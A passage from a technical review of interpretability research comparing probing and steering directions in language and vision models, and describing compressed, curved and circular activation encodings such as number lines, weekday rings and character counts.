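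Across the 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. High correlations are easy to get here because the directions form a smooth series. The predictions for Gemma were also often far too low. Even so, the explanation accounts for the position of the best steering directions in all six combinations of model and concept.

The best probing and steering directions also differed at other budgets and, where a comparison was possible, when activations were rotated. At side effects from a quarter to four times the chosen budget, the strongest steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding it, the best steering directions again lay further along the family than the best probing directions in all four cases where rotation could reach the budget. In the other two cases, rotation changed the model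 too little for a comparison.

The disadvantage of steering with a probe also depends on the concept. In a third experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered toward "unknown" so that models would decline trivia questions instead of giving wrong answers. They asked each question several times and singled out the questions to which the models gave inconsistent wrong answers. On these, the difference of means raised the share of refusals by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

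### PLS and Fisher's discriminant as detectors

*The Confidence Manifold* compared PLS, Fisher's discriminant and difference of means by how well each separated correct TruthfulQA answers from incorrect ones. The labels were binary and the goal was detection. The table gives the AUROC for the five models that have results for every method.

| Model | Fisher's discriminant | Difference of means, raw | Difference of means, standardised | PLS, one component | PLS, five components |
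|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.549 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.613 | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.842 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.924 |

One-component PLS and the standardised difference of means score the same to three decimals, both in this model and in the four others that have results for both methods, as expected from the algebra for binary labels. The first PLS component therefore improves on the raw difference of means only by rescaling the coordinates.

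Rescaling matters most in GPT-2, where it closes 0.25 of the 0.30 gap between the raw difference of means and five-component PLS. In the other four models, it closes between a tenth and a third of the gap, and further components account for the rest. Those components move the coefficients toward the filter, so the result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that filters detect better.

The low scores of Fisher's discriminant are more puzzling. Five-component PLS beat it by 7 to 22 percentage points in all nine models, even though the discriminant is also a filter. No other direction would detect better if the data were unlimited and the classes were Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. *The Confidence Manifold* attributes the gap to the discriminant's sensitivity to differences between the two classes' covariance matrices.

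One of the paper's tests counts against this explanation. After reducing the activations of Qwen2 7B to eight PLS components, Fisher's discriminant scored 0.913, the same as a classifier that assigns each answer to the nearer class mean, while logistic regression scored 0.910. Allowing each class its own covariance matrix raised the score only to 0.921. If unequal covariances were the main problem, the discriminant should have scored poorly here too, unless the relevant differences all lay in the discarded directions.

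A shortage of examples seems a more likely cause. The experiments used 640 to 1,280 examples per data set, while activations have 768 coordinates in GPT-2 and 3,584 in Qwen2 7B. That is too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix well, and the inverse of the estimate is least stable when the numbers of examples and coordinates are similar. The discriminant's deficit against one-component PLS was largest in GPT-2, at 0.17, and almost zero in Qwen2 7B, though the models differ in many other ways. Sadeghi and Becker's results also fit this explanation. With a ridge penalty of about τ, their discriminant reached at least 0.96 on TruthfulQA and easily beat the difference of means. The covariance matrix therefore helps detection if the method limits its reliance on the estimate, through either a penalty or a small number of components.

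### Class means after a PLS projection

*The Confidence Manifold* also concludes that two class means are enough for detection. In the space of eight PLS components, assigning an answer to the nearer mean scored within 0.02 of a trained linear probe in nine models. On Qwen2 7B, it did slightly better than the probe with at least 200 labelled examples.

This is not the same as using the difference of means on the original activations, because the PLS components already cancel some of the noise. In the earlier example with two coordinates, without standardising, the two component values are h₁ and 0.4·h₁ − h₂, and their covariances with the rating are 1 and 0.4. A difference of means computed from these values weights the original coordinates in the ratio

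h₁ + 0.4·(0.4·h₁ − h₂) = 1.16·h₁ − 0.4·h₂

That direction is 19 degrees from v, about halfway to the least-squares filter. Class means can therefore do well after PLS even when the raw difference of means is a poor detector.

PLS also helped when the researchers trained a detector on TruthfulQA and tested it on other data sets. On Qwen2 7B, reducing the activations to five PLS components before fitting the probe raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions, from 0.47 to 0.61 on common-sense questions, and from 0.69 to 0.79 on factual claims. Probes trained on each data set still score much higher.

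Changing the estimator cannot fix a direction learned from the wrong texts. On HaluEval, a data set of hallucinated answers, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two directions was only 0.08, although both were meant to represent correctness.

The choice of texts seems to matter less for steering in some settings. Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others. This is possible if every vector has a sizeable component along whatever direction the model uses for the behaviour.

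### When the two directions nearly coincide

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured how far the directions of logistic probes differ from the difference of means. The traits were compassion and honesty, and the labels were binary. They had each model respond to 50 training scenarios, once under instructions to behave well and once under instructions to behave badly, and averaged the activations over each response.

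Averaged over layers, the cosines for compassion were 0.99 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6 27B. For honesty they were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, and 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that honest and dishonest activations overlap more in Qwen, so the probe learns a direction away from the difference of means to classify them better. They conclude that logistic regression may be preferable when groups are hard to separate.

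A logistic probe weights each example by its prediction error, which supports part of this. If the groups are compact and far apart and the probe has a ridge penalty, its errors are about the same size for all examples within a group, so its direction stays close to the difference of means. But borderline and misclassified examples get more weight when the groups overlap.

That explains why overlap would change the probe's direction, but not whether the change improves detection. The 50 scenarios provide 100 averaged activations with thousands of coordinates each, so the probe could partly be fitting noise in a few difficult examples. Comparing the two directions' accuracy on new scenarios would settle this.

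These cosines are far above the 0.25 to 0.46 at the probing end of Sadeghi and Becker's family. Strongly contrasting instructions and averaging over whole responses probably made the groups in Herbster and colleagues' data easy to separate. If only the component along the difference of means steers, using the logistic direction would weaken the effect by 1% at a cosine of 0.99 and by 20% at 0.80, before any adjustment for side effects. For compassion, the choice of method therefore makes almost no difference to steering.

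### The case for a calibrated threshold

Herbster and colleagues see the decision boundary as the main advantage of logistic regression. They steer only the tokens whose projections fall on the wrong side of it. One of their methods moves these tokens to a target position, and another moves them toward or past their mirror image across the boundary.

A second model scored Llama's honesty from 0 to 100. Instructions to deceive lowered the average from 93 to 24. Adding the same vector to every token raised the average to 75, while the target method raised it to 77 and the mirror method to 62. The target and mirror methods, which are both selective, generally preserved the model's other abilities better than adding the vector to every token, and they caused less repetition in long conversations.

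A researcher can also get a useful threshold without a logistic direction, by projecting the activations onto the difference of means and fitting a logistic regression to that single number. The threshold then lies along the steering direction. With graded labels, the researcher could instead regress the ratings on the projection to estimate each sentence's rating, and then steer only the sentences with estimates below 4, or below any other point on the scale.

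Sadeghi and Becker combined the two directions instead. They used a probe to flag trivia questions that a model probably couldn't answer, then steered only those questions along the difference of means. They compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost about as many correct answers. On the inconsistent wrong answers, the combination raised refusals by 29 percentage points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma.

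A probe isn't always the best way to decide when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker required in advance that selective steering keep at least 80% of the gain in refusals on these questions and cause at most half of the unwanted refusals. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, while a simpler gate based on the uncertainty of the model's first answer token met it only in Llama.

### Carrying directions between models

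Probes also transferred better between models than steering directions did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. They fitted linear maps between pairs of models on neutral text and used the appropriate map for each kind of direction. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's own above-chance AUROC. A transferred steering direction, computed as a difference of means, kept 44% to 93% of the receiving model's own steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons.

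The two percentages measure different things, and losses are hard to see in an AUROC close to 1. On a scale with no upper limit, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. However, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

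### Stopping a classifier from using a concept

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead aimed to train an image classifier not to rely on a concept. They tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed waterbirds over water or landbirds over land, so a classifier could get every training label right from the background alone.

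They kept the image network DINOv2 fixed and trained either a linear or a small nonlinear classifier on its 384-dimensional activations. They estimated a direction for the background from binary labels, then added a penalty to the classifier's training. The penalty was large when the classifier's output changed quickly along that direction and the activation lay far along it. They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

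The directions compared came from continuum regression, a family in which γ sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0, the Fisher end, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for the linear classifier and 63% for the nonlinear one, both lower than with a logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell as the direction approached the first principal component. Moving from γ = 1, which gives the difference of means, to about γ = 1.5 raised the nonlinear classifier's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points but did not improve the linear classifier's.

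The two-coordinate example shows why penalising the filter can fail. A strong penalty along a direction forces the classifier's weights to be perpendicular to it. Weights of (0.8, 1) are perpendicular to the filter (1, −0.8), so they are not penalised, but the output still rises by 0.8 for every rating point. A strong penalty along v instead prevents the output from changing with the rating.

The size of the gap may not hold for filters in general. Fel and colleagues estimated the directions on a validation set of 512 images, which is too few to reliably invert a covariance matrix with 384 coordinates. A ridge penalty might have improved the Fisher end considerably. The photographs also suited the difference of means, because every bird in the validation set appeared on both backgrounds, so the type of bird couldn't influence the estimate.

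The plateau beyond γ = 1 doesn't follow from the argument about v. Fel and colleagues suggest that penalties work best along high-variance directions, because a classifier would otherwise use them. That could favour a somewhat larger γ, but a gain of 1.5 points in one of two classifiers is weak evidence for going beyond the difference of means.

### Noise and correlated concepts

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found difference-of-means vectors to be more robust to noise than vectors from linear classifiers. Pahde and colleagues call the difference-of-means vectors pattern-based concept activation vectors. Their result also concerns the presence or absence of concepts, and it fits the algebra because noise unrelated to the label changes the filter but not the expected difference of means.

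Other concepts that accompany the label shift the difference of means too, despite its robustness to noise. This problem can be large for logistic probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared ordinary probes with probes trained without any images of the concept. The average cosine between the two was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room.

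Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore argue against judging a direction by classification accuracy alone. They propose other measures, such as whether the direction responds to the part of the image that contains the concept and whether it is robust to changes in the image. Probes did better on these measures when they ignored where the concept appeared in the image or were trained using its outline. A comparable test for sentences would use texts whose pleasantness conflicts with their vocabulary, such as a friendly obituary or a bitter complaint written in cheerful words.

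### From two groups to a graded score

Under proportional encoding, the results for binary labels also apply to ratings. If a researcher cuts the ratings into two groups, ratings still vary within each group, so the within-group covariance matrix is N plus a multiple of vvᵀ. As shown earlier, adding such a multiple doesn't change the direction obtained by applying the inverse to v. With unlimited data, every member of Sadeghi and Becker's family therefore matches the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹c computed from the full ratings with the same λ. So we should expect filters to predict ratings better and directions near the pattern to steer better, as with two groups. With limited data, the full ratings give more precise estimates.

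This argument fails if the activations follow a curved path, because the direction then depends on how the scores are split. Binary experiments can't show which split gives the direction that steers best at each point on the scale.

Binary comparisons also leave out the size and regularity of the steps. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far the output moved while the side effect was small. The side effect grows roughly with the square of the steering strength, so their sixteenfold range of side-effect budgets covers only about a fourfold range of strengths. Someone who wants to move a sentence from 2 to 8 on the pleasantness scale needs to know whether the output keeps rising, and by equal amounts, over a much longer distance.

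*The Confidence Manifold* offers some evidence that a binary direction can have a graded effect. Steering Qwen2 7B along a probe's weights at strengths from −5 to 5 steadily lowered its error rate from 0.61 to 0.52, while steering along random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than a percentage point. But the error rate is a share of questions, so it could change smoothly because different answers flip at different strengths, even if no single answer changes by degrees.

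The graded editing experiments on birth years and verb bias don't settle this question either, because they compared components within one method and didn't compare a filter with a pattern.

A graded version of Sadeghi and Becker's experiment could use existing labels. Yelp reviews come with one to five stars, and the trivia data include the number of correct answers among a model's six attempts, which Sadeghi and Becker reduced to whether any attempt was correct. A researcher could compute the same family of directions from the stars, steer reviews at increasing strengths within a limit on side effects, and compare how evenly the predicted star rating rises along each direction.

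## Compressed, curved and circular encodings in trained models

Researchers have found that average activations in trained networks can follow paths with shrinking steps, paths that curve through several dimensions, or closed rings. Linear probes can decode many of these encodings accurately, even where steering along a single direction may fail.

### Compressed number lines

People tend to place numbers on a roughly logarithmic mental scale, which gives small numbers more room than large ones. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same compression in six language models. The prompts repeated each number around an equals sign ("a=a, b=b, x="), and the researchers saved the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers were grouped around successive powers of ten. The researchers projected the activations onto a single direction, either the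 first principal component or a PLS component fitted to the raw numbers, and averaged the projections within each group.

They then estimated β, the ratio of each step between neighbouring groups to the step before it. In a proportional encoding, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100, so β is 10. A logarithmic encoding has equal steps between powers of ten, so β is 1. As a control, they repeated the procedure with strings of random letters that took as many tokens as the numbers.

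| Model | β, numbers, first principal component | β, numbers, PLS | β, letters, first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.60 |

Along the first principal component, every model compresses numbers about as much as a logarithm does, or more. PLS shows less compression, though the figure for Mistral is too uncertain to be very informative, with a standard deviation of 8.28. AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that PLS distorts the spacing because it uses the labels. But that shouldn't happen on a straight path, because the spacing of the group averages would be the same along any direction, up to a constant factor, and both methods would give the same β.

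The gap could have several causes. The table uses the layer where each method explained the most variance, so the columns often compare different layers. The path may also be curved. With raw numbers as labels, the largest numbers dominate the covariance. If there were four equal groups at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the group at 10,000 would account for 74% of the sum of squared deviations. PLS would then find the direction that separates the largest numbers from the rest, and the last step would look long. Overfitting would have a similar effect if the projected numbers were also the ones used for fitting.

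Some of the compression may also reflect length rather than magnitude. Random letter strings have no magnitude, yet in Pythia and Mistral the first principal component ordered them by length with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia the steps shrank as they did for numbers, and in Mistral they shrank even faster. Numbers did line up better overall, since the first component explained 31% to 60% of their variance, against 16% to 24% for letters. Most of the groups also straddle a power of ten, where the number of digits changes, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines whether encodings jump at such boundaries. The number of digits is a rounded logarithm, so a model that encoded only the number of digits would also have a β of 1.

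For birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, one PLS component had a rank correlation of 0.84 and a β of 0.50, meaning that each step between the four bands, ordered from earliest to latest, was half as long as the one before. A logarithm can't explain this, because logarithmic steps shrink by only a tenth between 1800 and 2000. If the bands held equal numbers of people, the earliest band would span the most years, and that alone could make the first step the longest.

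If numbers lie on a straight but compressed path, their logarithms are better labels than the numbers themselves. Least squares on the logarithms gives the direction for prediction, and their covariance with the activations gives the direction for steering. Each equal step along the steering direction should then multiply the number by a constant factor rather than add a constant amount, which may partly explain the enormous jumps when Heinzerling and Inui edited populations.

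### Character counts on a twisting curve

Emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the line breaks, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists only of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

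A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, almost the same as the 0.986 for a noise-free semicircle, and the path bends here too. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the averages, which is the band-average method with one band per count. Six components were needed to capture 95% of the variance, and the averages form a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. As two counts move apart, the cosine between their averages falls below zero and then rises again.

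One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the curvature is that a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations have similar lengths. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the activations for high counts would have to be much longer than those for low counts, which is a problem in a transformer because its normalisation steps rescale activations. Gurnee and colleagues got similar twists in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

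The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads compare activations using dot products. If the count a and the width b were positions on a line, their product would grow with both and wouldn't show whether they were close. On a circle, the dot product of two points at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles are equal. In Haiku, some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the dot product peaks shortly before the line is full. The rotation raises the cosine between matching counts and widths from at most about 0.25 to close to 1.

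To change the model's count, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for the true count, and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six-dimensional space, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The edit therefore uses a separate difference of means for each pair of counts.

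So least squares works well for monitoring the count. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. On geometric grounds, a single covariance direction is a poor choice for editing the count, because it averages over all the bends and an edit along it soon leaves the curve. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this.

### Weekdays, months and digits

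*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for properties that need more than one dimension. These autoencoders are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few components out of a large set. The search found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one ring and the months of the year in another. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the rings to answer questions that involve adding days or months.

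If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring and numbered from 1 to 7, the best single direction in the ring's plane predicts the numbers with an R² of 0.66. Starting the week on Sunday instead of Monday turns the covariance direction by 51 degrees. As with times of day, the sine and cosine of the position are better labels. A probe on the whole activation might still reach an R² of 1, because the average activations for the seven days normally span six dimensions, and a linear function can take any seven values on them. That fit would show that the model distinguishes the days, but not that it orders them.

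The 2024 paper also reported that the rings represent time continuously, with early hours shifting a day's activation toward the previous day and late hours shifting it toward the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combined each day with 22 clock times. If the ring represented time continuously, midnight would lie halfway between two days, about 26 degrees from each. The largest shift they measured was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

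They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring toward a neighbouring day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Adding the displacement from early to late times, with its component in the plane of the ring removed, changed the prediction by one to two hours. A straight direction therefore steered the predicted time of day more effectively than the curved path.

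The ring behaved like seven separate states. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around it at constant speed at layer 2, the output changed little near each day's position and quickly in between. Activations from web page excerpts clustered around seven positions, with none in between. It therefore makes sense to change the day by replacing one day's average activation with another's, and points halfway between them may not mean anything.

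Language models also encode numbers periodically. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), cited in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), found that models place numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Levy and Geva (2024), as described by AlquBoj and colleagues, used circular probes to read individual digits from activations.

Standard linear methods can easily miss circular codes. For example, a circle that completes one turn every ten numbers identifies the last digit, but for whole numbers from 0 to 99, the best linear prediction of the number from that circle has an R² of only 0.006. Least squares or PLS fitted to the number would therefore mostly miss the circle, even though exact addition requires the last digit. One can find the circle by regressing the activations on the sine and cosine of 2πx/10, where x is the number.

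Finding a circle doesn't prove that the model computes with it. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama can represent a cyclic concept on a circle and still solve problems about it by ordinary base-10 addition.

### Straight directions inside curved encodings

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a helix to show why an encoding that is easy to read can be hard to steer. Let the average activation for a value t be

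φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

The first coordinate is t itself, so least squares recovers it exactly. The covariance direction is also close to the first axis, 17 degrees away if t covers one full turn and 2 degrees away if it covers three. But adding π to the first coordinate leaves the other two unchanged, so the activation ends up two units from the point on the helix that represents t + π. A vector that follows the helix has to change direction as t changes.

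Whether leaving the helix matters depends on what later layers use. Hindupur and colleagues found a task for which a straight direction was enough. They asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. At layer 13, the activations for different numbers follow a visible curve. They looked for a single direction such that replacing only the activation's component along it with the component from another prompt would change which number the model chose.

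The direction they found did this in 94% of held-out cases. In one example, the model had to compare 12 with 61, and it answered 12 after receiving the component from a prompt in which the first number was 99. The edit made the model treat the first number as the larger one but still write it as 12.

Comparing two numbers requires only their order, so even a compressed line is enough. Later in the network, Qwen combines the numbers along two nearly perpendicular directions, and a straight boundary separates the cases in which the first is larger. Similarly, when Haiku finally predicts whether to break a line, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Haiku seems to need its strongly curved encoding earlier, to compute how many characters are left.

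Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train their direction on its effect on the answer. With 16 training examples, the direction succeeded on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128 to reduce overfitting. For three-digit numbers, two runs gave directions with a cosine of 0.82 and success rates of 86% and 80%. They note that the model may also reach the same answer in other ways. For the second number in each pair, they used the first principal component. These results show that a curved encoding can contain a straight direction good enough for steering one particular computation, but not that PLS would find the same directions.

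### Distance on two scales

Some paths bend because a task needs more precision at some points than at others. MolmoBot is a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. While the arm approaches an object, misjudging the distance by a few centimetres is harmless, but the final grasp requires much more accuracy.

The study of vision-language-action models with the helix example fitted one probe to distances below 15 cm and another to distances from 15 to 70 cm, and the cosine between them was 0.04. Noise explains part of this low cosine, since two probes fitted to different halves of the data for the same range had a cosine of only about 0.2. But in simulated data with a single distance direction, the near and far probes had a cosine above 0.9. Deleting 32 directions that predicted far distances reduced the R² for far distances from 0.84 to almost zero but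 left the R² for near distances at 0.71.

Average activations therefore seem to follow an L-shaped path, with one arm for near distances and the other for far ones. A probe's direction also depends on noise, so a difference in noise between the two ranges could make their probes point in different directions, but the deletion test makes this explanation less likely. Separate least-squares probes for the two ranges predict distance better than a single probe. A single covariance direction would point somewhere between the arms. To find the direction of each arm, a researcher could regress the activations jointly on the distance capped at 15 cm and the amount by which the distance exceeds 15 cm.

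### Steering along a fitted curve

When the average activation is known for each value of a concept, it is possible to draw a curve through the averages and steer along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were small addition problems, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The method works as follows:

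1. Save the activations at layer 28 and project them onto their first 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same correct answer.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, through the averages in order.
4. Replace the model's activation with successive points on the curve between a starting value and a target value.

The comparison method moves along the straight line between the same two averages. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, through the model's normal output probabilities, and measured how far the steered outputs were from it.

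| Concept | Distance from normal outputs, straight line | Distance from normal outputs, curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve reduced the distance by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0 for all four concepts. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the values in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single value.

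This is unsurprising if the days lie on a ring. On an evenly spaced ring of radius 1, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is 0.81 from Wednesday and Thursday, 0.97 from Tuesday and Friday, and no more than 1.22 from any other day. These distances are similar, so there is little reason to expect the model to favour Wednesday or Thursday.

Both routes end at the same average activation, so the difference of means between two values works as well as the curve if the only goal is to reach the target. The curve does better at intermediate values, partly because it is built to pass through the average activation for each one. For example, a model steered along the curve from Tuesday to Friday receives the average activation for "Wednesday" answers on the way.

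In a more informative reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve in the search. For weekdays, months and letters, the activations they found followed the curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. The curve was much less accurate for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

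Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations largely determine the next word. Gupta and colleagues found that the same kind of steering produced fairly smooth changes at layer 28 but abrupt ones at layer 2. The smooth transitions between weekdays may therefore reflect how the model chooses among the seven day names more than how it represents time.

### When following the curve does not help

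In one case in the robot study, steering along a curve had the opposite of the obvious effect. MolmoBot's wrist can turn from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees. The two ends are only about 14 degrees apart in space, but their activations are far apart, so the activations form an open arc instead of a circle. To move along this arc, the researchers trained an autoencoder to map activations onto a circle, rotated the position by the desired angle, and mapped the change back to the activation.

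For each degree of rotation the researchers wrote into the activation, the robot's next action turned the wrist a third of a degree in the opposite direction. When they repeated the edit at every step, the wrist turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle, again in the opposite direction. The arc apparently represents the wrist's current position, so changing it led the network to correct an error that didn't exist. Once the researchers understood this, they could predict which way the wrist would turn, but a better estimate of the arc would not have shown them.

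A single straight direction, rather than a curve, was enough to reverse the command to the gripper, which either opens or closes. That direction also moved the arm's joints slightly, but using more directions removed this side effect.

Curveball steering, which Raval and colleagues tested on simulated spheres, needs only two labelled groups, so it can be used for the many behaviours that have no ordered series of averages through which to draw a curve. It maps activations into a new space with polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which in effect adds products of up to two or three coordinates before finding the principal components. It then shifts the activation along the difference between the group means in the new space, a straight line that generally becomes a curve in the original space. Finally, it searches for an activation in the original space that corresponds to the result,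 and adds back whatever part of the starting activation the mapping failed to capture.

Raval and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini. They report that it beat linear steering on multiple-choice tests of traits such as power-seeking, with substantial gains for many emotional traits in free text. In their simulation, the curved route was consistently better at reaching the target only when the sphere's radius was below about 1.25. On flatter surfaces, the difference of means did about as well.

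Their evidence that real activations are curved is weaker than it looks. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points, measured with the decoders, by the straight-line distance between the points' compressed versions. They take ratios far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even for flat data. The path length also grows where the autoencoders disagree, which may happen just because data are scarce there.

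Other methods avoid drawing the curve by hand. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) cover a curved region with a series of linear probes and use them to steer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) extends the approach of Wurgaft and colleagues by using an autoencoder to learn the curved surface without labels.

### The cost of estimating a curve

Curves are unusually easy to fit for weekdays and ages, because researchers can write many nearly identical prompts for each value. Ratings of ordinary sentences are much noisier. The standard example has 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 sentences and activations that move in exact proportion to the score. If its ratings are evenly spread and we divide them into ten bands, the difference between the average activations of two neighbouring bands has an expected cosine of only 0.12 with v, compared with 0.84 for the covariance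 direction from all the sentences. A curve through the ten averages would mostly follow noise. Projecting onto the leading principal components first, as Wurgaft and colleagues do, would remove only some of the noise.

A less demanding option is to fit one covariance direction to the lower half of the scale and another to the upper half, then steer each sentence with the direction for its half. In the same example, each direction has an expected cosine of 0.48. Splitting the scale is worthwhile only if the path bends enough to outweigh the lost precision. Choi and Weber found only modest curvature for emotions, so with 1,000 rated sentences, a single covariance direction is probably better for steering pleasantness.
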